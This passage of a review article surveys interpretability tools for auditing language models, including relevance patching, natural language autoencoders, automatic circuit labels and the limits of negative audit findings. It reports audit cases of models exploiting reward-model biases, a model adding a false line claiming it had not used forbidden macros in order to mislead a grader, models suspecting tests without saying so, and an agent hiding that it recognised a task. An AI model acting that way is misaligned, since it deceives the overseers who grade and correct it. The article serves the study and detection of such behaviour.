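A model that reads an advertisement for a black car represents the colour internally, even if its decision rule ignores colour. A tool that reports everything the model represents will mention colour, so an auditor may wrongly conclude that the rule uses it. To help the auditor, a tool has to show which facts the decision depends on.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on the car models by examining what determined the score each tool gave to a fact. With relevance patching, about 56 per cent of the variation in scores came from whether the fact was part of the rule. With the logit lens, which turns activity in the middle of the network into a provisional guess at the next word, only about 2 per cent came from this, and another 47 per cent came from which fact it was, whether or not the rule used it. Scores from sparse autoencoder features were no better than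 chance at picking out the facts in the rule.

The breakdown leaves out circuit tracing, so it is less certain why that method performed poorly. The tracing tool relied on features that other researchers had prepared for Gemma 2, and these may have been poorly suited to a rule that the model learned later. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this circuit tracer on these models than against circuits in general. The study also did not look for minimal circuits or compare small circuits with large ones.

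Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Suppose that an auditor already has some examples *D* and the model's own explanation *V*, and wants to predict the model's answer *Y* to a new input *X*. If Acc is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the material listed, then adding a tool's output *W* satisfies

$$0 \le \text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

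The quantity *I* measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer beyond what the auditor could already work out. It is expressed in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A tool that reveals 0.02 nats can raise the auditor's best possible accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and a tool that reveals nothing new can't raise it at all.

This limit holds even for a perfect reader, so it applies to human auditors as well as AI agents. GPT-5.1 is not a perfect reader, and it may have failed with a circuit that contained the information it needed. A person might also be unable to use the relevance patching output that GPT-5.1 used successfully.

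### Putting internal activity into plain language

Feature lists and gradient scores both need interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to remove that step with natural language autoencoders. One language model turns a snapshot of another model's internal activity into a few short paragraphs of English, and a second model tries to rebuild the snapshot from that text alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. The text uses words the reader already knows, and it has to stay under 500 tokens, which makes it a compressed explanation.

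The reward does not require the text to make sense. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the describing model on ordinary summaries, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style. In some early runs without the first step, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions became more accurate, which shows that a short, accurate code can be unreadable to people. Even with both safeguards, the writing got worse during training.

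The finished descriptions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, but they contained many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, a description might name a source the text never mentioned. Statements about general themes were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several points in a text were more reliable. The researchers therefore looked for themes that the descriptions repeated. An auditor who read only one description, or took every sentence literally, would probably be misled.

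Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the tool to AI auditors based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked them to investigate the model from Marks and colleagues' game. The auditors succeeded if they discovered that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models. Some did so using the tool's descriptions, without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text didn't help. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found the model's internal activity described as a known bias of reward models.

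This is a better result for internal evidence than most of those in AuditBench and Pando, but it depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions of activity just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found the relevant feature there, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that information.

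### Evidence in assessments before release

Anthropic also used these descriptions when it audited two of its models before deployment. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as really being a Russian speaker. This led researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

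In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and they influenced the final answer more than the feature for the tool's result did.

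This graph is the closest thing to a circuit among the evidence that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe from these audits. The researchers used it to check an explanation they already had for the behaviour, rather than to find the smallest faithful circuit.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview produced a more worrying example. The model had instructions not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. Its written reasoning contained no explanation, but the descriptions of its internal activity referred to misleading whoever would grade the work.

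Tests before release are also less informative if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of its responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned this suspicion. The researchers advise against reading these percentages literally, because the measure can only compare situations. A panel could reasonably use the measure to decide which test results to trust less.

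### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. To rebuild a snapshot, the second model needs the text only to identify the internal state, not to explain what that state does.

Their example is a description with two parts. The first says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the state, even though an auditor would care most about the second. If someone replaced the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

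Researchers can test such a claim by changing the state and watching what the model does. In one case, a model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced its "Texas" feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the feature did, the answer probably would not have changed to "Sacramento".

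Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run tests of this kind. In one, a model was more likely to give even numbers because its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference to the model's internal activity, the model gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link but doubt that it shows a belief, since changing the model's representation of its instructions could have the same effect. Similarly, they argue that a state that tracks artificial-looking prompts would differ between tests and real use even if the model had no belief about being tested.

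Both sides agree that people should treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them against other evidence. Šekrst and Geld argue that such evidence is missing where auditors need it most, because nobody has an independent record of a real model's hidden aims. This objection is strong for claims about what a model believes but weaker for claims about what it will do, because an auditor can test those. The AI auditor that saw features about regulation asked the model about legislation, and the researchers who read about a Russian speaker searched the training data, both without having to settle what the model believed.

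Šekrst and Geld propose splitting each description into the part that identifies a state and the part that explains it, and marking the explanation as a hypothesis until it passes a test on the model. They also propose publishing how often the tool makes statements that people can check and find false. The descriptions would be longer, but an auditor could see which part the reconstruction score supports.

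### Automatic labels for circuits

Circuit diagrams need labels too, and people usually write them by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. The system traces a circuit through a model's neurons and records which input words drive each neuron and which output words it promotes. It then groups neurons with similar records, and a language model labels each group. The groups resemble chunks, although the researchers still choose the number of groups.

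To score a label, another AI reads it and predicts the group's behaviour. A score of 1 means that the predictions match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Here are some scores for a circuit that answers questions like the one about Dallas:

| Group | Input words: human label | Input words: AI label | Output words: human label | Output words: AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
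| Say "Austin" | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Average of eight groups | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The AI labels were about as good as the human ones for inputs and better for outputs. Part of that lead may come from generating several candidate labels and keeping the one with the best score. The reader in this test was also an AI, so people might find different labels clearest.

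Researchers can also judge automatic labels by comparing them with published human accounts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six known circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent's labels seemed competitive with the experts', but the researchers found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

Sometimes the human label was doubtful, but an automatic system that disagreed with it would still lose marks. Earlier researchers had called one attention head in a small model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the preceding token. On 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. The label is short and easy to remember, but someone who relied on it would often be wrong about what the head does.

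The agent also already knew some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects, it listed the attention heads and their roles without running an experiment. The agent didn't rely on memory alone, since its performance fell sharply when the researchers scrambled most of its experimental results. But it never mentioned that it recognised the task, so someone reading its reports would not have known that it did.

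Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no human account. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The check can test whether an automatic system has grouped the right parts together, but not whether the group's label is true or whether people will understand it.

### Reassurance from an incomplete search

Most of the successes in this section are positive findings, which someone could then confirm. An auditor found signs of a bias and then got the model to display it, or suspected faulty training data and then found it. Barez and colleagues worry more about negative findings. They imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, although one could be in the other 70 per cent.

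The detection rates in AuditBench suggest that a negative finding is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds the behaviour 58 per cent of the time, as the best tool did, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. At a detection rate of 22 per cent, the average on the hardest models, the probability falls only to about 8 per cent. The AI auditors always submitted guesses, so a real audit would also need a way to reject false ones.

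Even a careful explanation can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Researchers published an account of the networks' method in 2023. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third team later showed that both had gaps. Several groups of specialists had studied these networks closely, and the networks were tiny compared with the models that companies release.

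Barez and colleagues want teams to state how much of a model they examined and with what tools. For example, a team should report that it found no deception circuit among the parts and connections with attribution scores in the top tenth, rather than that no such circuit exists. This wording is longer and less satisfying, but a review panel needs the detail because people tend to neglect what an explanation leaves out, and a small circuit diagram doesn't remind them of the parts that nobody examined.

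For audits, they recommend behavioural tests, automated auditing with language models, and probes, which are simple programs that look for a chosen concept in a network's activity. They suggest circuit discovery for monitoring a model while it runs and for checking whether its stated reasoning matches its computation. These recommendations fit the results from AuditBench and Pando, where prompting tools and gradients helped the AI auditors most.
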